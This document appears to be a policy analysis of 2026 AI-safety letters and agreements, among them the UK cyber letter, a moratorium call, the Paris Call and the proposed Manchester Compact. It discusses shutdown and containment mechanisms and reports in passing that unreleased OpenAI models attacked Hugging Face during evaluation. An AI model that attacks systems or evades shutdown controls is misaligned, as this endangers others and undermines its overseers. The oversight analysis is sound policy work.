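On 15 April, four months before the cyber defence letter, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and security minister, Dan Jarvis, published *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders. They were responding to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos a week earlier. The government's AI Security Institute had tested the model and found it much better at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

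The ministers asked every British business to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, and rehearse for a serious incident;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software and strong passwords;
- follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks.

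Businesses would pay for most of this themselves. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that certification was not expensive or difficult for most businesses, and that small organisations with the certificate could get free cyber insurance. They did not ask the companies that build the models to do anything.

A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, pointed operators of essential services to the letter. An Ofcom official described Mythos as "incrementally" better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". Either way, the operators had reason to pay attention, because Ofcom can fine them for poor security under existing law, a penalty that no recipient of an industry letter faces.

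In a speech at the CYBERUK conference on 22 April, Jarvis called on leading AI companies to help the government build systems that could find and fix weaknesses in critical networks without human involvement, according to the UK government. The announcement did not name any company that had agreed, and Jarvis set no budget or deadline for the joint work, so a company could endorse the idea without acting on it. OpenAI had expanded its trusted access programme the night before the ministers' letter appeared, too early for the expansion to count as a reply.

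He invited other businesses to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which requires signatories to make security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and demand Cyber Essentials certificates across their supply chains. His colleague Baroness Lloyd had already written to the heads of more than 180 leading companies about the pledge, and the government planned to launch it formally later in the year.

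Jarvis also promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including at small and medium-sized businesses. OpenAI and its co-signatories asked for this kind of public spending in August. The sum is modest. Divided among Britain's roughly 5.5 million small and medium-sized businesses, £30 million a year would come to less than £6 each.

### September: a call for control and a call for a moratorium

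On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI, the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, released a declaration that the most advanced models must stay under human control. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted mandatory safety tests, independent evaluations and more openness from companies. They also proposed to examine whether the world needed an international body to set common standards and share information about incidents.

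Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa were among the countries that joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The countries with the most advanced AI companies were therefore missing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the declaration in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) but said the urgency required practical solutions. In October about 400 researchers went further than the leaders by calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

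Civil society groups wanted much more than tests, and on 29 September they called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts signed the call, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Some signatories belong to IFEX, a network of organisations that defend free expression. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text.

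The signatories treated the executives' calls for a slowdown as a "significant admission". They argued that voluntary commitments had failed, because companies speed up again after each warning while governments keep discussing rules. In 2023 critics had complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. These signatories cited fraud, surveillance, weapons and lost entry-level jobs alongside the possible threat to humanity's existence.

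They called on governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding treaty. They called on companies to immediately stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and on investors to pause their funding, disclose how much they had at stake and press companies to comply. No earlier industry letter had asked anything of investors, although they supply the money for each new generation of models.

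The moratorium would end only when five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify models before release, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, and report serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies have a continuing legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and their executives can face civil and criminal liability.
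4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
5. Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The disclosure of spending would have been useful in August, when the signatories of the cyber defence letter asked frontier AI companies for "significant funding" and nobody outside those companies could tell what they were already spending. The liability condition also covers something the August letter left out.

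The main weakness is the definition of which models the moratorium covers. The signatories apply it to "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, which could mean only the next generation or also include models that more than a billion people already use. The 2023 pause letter at least named GPT-4 as its threshold. On the broad reading, a water utility would have to stop using a frontier model to find weaknesses in its own systems, while a criminal could keep using a downloaded model.

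The moratorium could also last for many years, because assessors would have to certify models against "internationally agreed" standards and governments have not agreed on any. A long moratorium may suit signatories who think the technology is too dangerous to build, but a government would find it harder to accept than a pause with an end date. No government has imposed a moratorium, and Amodei, whose call the signatories had cited as an admission, still opposes a general stop.

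### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not joined the September declaration, held his own meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike most open letters, the Paris Call contains promises by its signatories, both governments and companies.

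The promises in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cover evaluating models, holding developers accountable, and sharing information about incidents, and most come with a qualification.

| Promise | Who makes it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose models' abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | None |
| Support tests by independent evaluators | Developers | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
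| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Only for operations within their control |
| Publish the results of evaluations in a standard format | All signatories | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Share information about serious incidents | All signatories | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Governments | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
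| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | They only recognise the need |

The shutdown promise has attracted the most attention. It covers training and internal use, so companies would have to be able to stop unreleased models. This improves on rules that apply only at release, which would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI was still evaluating them. A company can stop a model in its own data centre by cutting off its computing power and cancelling the passwords its agents use. But Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which all signed, publish or host open-weight models, and the promise does not cover these once users have downloaded them. The signatories acknowledged the danger that users remove a model's safeguards, but did not promise any specific measure against it.

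A shutdown mechanism also helps only if somebody uses it in time. The Paris signatories did not say what should trigger a shutdown, how quickly it should work or who may order one. They left that decision to the developer, whereas the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the American bill from July, would let a government minister give the order.

The promises on testing required little of some signatories. Anthropic had already given outside evaluators employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced similar agreements within days of the Paris meeting. The whistleblower promise was a bigger step. In 2024 *A Right to Warn*, an open letter from AI company employees, had asked the companies for an anonymous way to reach regulators, and in Paris governments offered to provide a confidential one.

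### Who signed and who checks

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits the civil society groups and one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

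The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta were also absent. Musk's SpaceXAI is on neither list. Germany and Spain had supported the September declaration but did not sign this text, so governments that want more control over AI have not yet formed a stable group.

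The signatories set up no body to check whether anyone keeps these promises. They rely on national authorities, and commit to "strict compliance" with the safety standards those authorities set or recognise. In France and the Netherlands, this commitment has substance because the EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but those duties already applied before the meeting. In countries without such standards, the commitment requires nothing. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the urgent needs and the Canadian version does not, but no version specifies who would verify what.

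CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the Paris Call was too weak and had wanted a firmer rule. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September with CeSIA and The Future Society, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect still signed the Paris Call, which mentions loss of control as a risk but sets no such limit.

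No signatory appears to have answered CeSIA in public. The signatories' best defence is that nobody can enforce a limit until there is a shared format for test results and common definitions of an incident. But companies' uneven record on their 2023 promises to the White House supports CeSIA. The Paris signatories would have a better answer if they had set a date for publishing their first comparable test results.

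### Burnham's Manchester Compact

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global deal on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

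Burnham named and outlined the plan on 30 November, the day Amodei published his proposals for a law. Speaking to a parliamentary committee, he called for a Manchester Compact built on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Its four parts would be human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

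Burnham's evidence came from a letter dated 29 November, in which two directors of the AI Security Institute told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. One sign they gave of how far automation has gone was that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also pointed to signs that hackers had used AI in an attack on the work and pensions ministry the previous week.

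Burnham wants a G20 agreement during 2027, and Britain will pursue it before introducing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a British law in September. Pursuing the G20 agreement first delays a law that needs only Parliament's approval, while the agreement needs consensus among G20 members, including the United States and China. President Trump had told foreign leaders eleven days earlier that his government opposed robust regulation.

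Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists reservations in Washington among the obstacles, along with China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and the short time available. The title means "coalition of the willing", which suggests a fallback in which Britain signs with whichever countries agree. That would be quicker but could repeat the main weakness of the Paris Call.

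Even a successful compact might come late by some executives' estimates. The 6-to-12-month period in Amodei's September warning ends in September 2027, but G20 leaders usually meet in the last months of the year.

### Four open letters side by side

By the autumn many groups had published appeals, and Jason Pielemeier compared four of them in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). He directs the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups. He is not neutral, because the initiative helps run the project that issued one of the four, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

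| Letter | Date in 2026 | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | 1,386 AI company employees | Tools to control the speed of development |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September | More than 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | Terms on which evaluators work inside companies |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Principles for independent testing |
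| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October | 84 academics, groups and experts, mostly from the global majority | Human rights and wider participation |

("Global majority" refers to the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West.)

Pielemeier found that all four groups were responding to the speed of AI development and wanted independent oversight. All but *Pacing the Frontier* also called for shared standards. His reading of the employees' statement is generous. The employees wrote that society may need time to "strengthen oversight", but did not ask for independent evaluators or propose what oversight should look like.

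He finds coordination lacking. The organisers worked separately at about the same time, few people signed more than one letter, and the groups' priorities differed. An official who receives four appeals can easily answer the least demanding one. But agreement among groups that did not coordinate is better evidence than agreement within a single campaign, where organisers choose whom to ask. Merging would probably help the two letters about evaluation most, because a company that faces two sets of conditions can choose between them.

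### Duties, detail and checking

Several of the texts published in 2026 differ sharply in who would have to act, what they would have to do and who would find out if they didn't.

| Text | Who has to act | Most specific request or promise | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers' letter, April | Every British business | Obtain a Cyber Essentials certificate | The assessor who issues it |
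| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | US government | Support an international effort to develop tools | Nobody |
| Cyber defence letter, August | Governments, AI and security companies, every organisation | Speed up trusted access programmes | Nobody |
| Moratorium statement, September | Governments, AI companies, investors | Stop developing and selling frontier AI at once | Independent regulators and assessors |
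| Paris Call, November | The governments and companies that signed | Build shutdown mechanisms | National authorities, where they have the power |
| Amodei's outline, November | Frontier AI companies | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger model to build the next | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Not yet settled | Keep AI under human control | Independent checkers, not yet named |

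Government requests also vary in precision. The ministers' request for a certificate is the easiest in the table to check, although at the basic level an assessor only reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. Jarvis's appeal to AI developers a week later was as open-ended as anything the industry has published.

The texts tend to be worded most firmly when their writers would not have to comply with them. Campaigners who build no models demanded that developers stop immediately and that executives face criminal liability. The participants in Paris, who would have to keep their own promises, added "where appropriate" and agreed to explore whether a mechanism would help. Amodei is a partial exception, since he proposed detailed rules for his own company, but they will not bind Anthropic until Congress passes them.

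Only governments can turn their own texts into law. British ministers mentioned in April that a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already going through Parliament. The governments that signed in Paris could likewise require developers within their borders to demonstrate a shutdown to an inspector once a year, without waiting for the United States, China or the G20.
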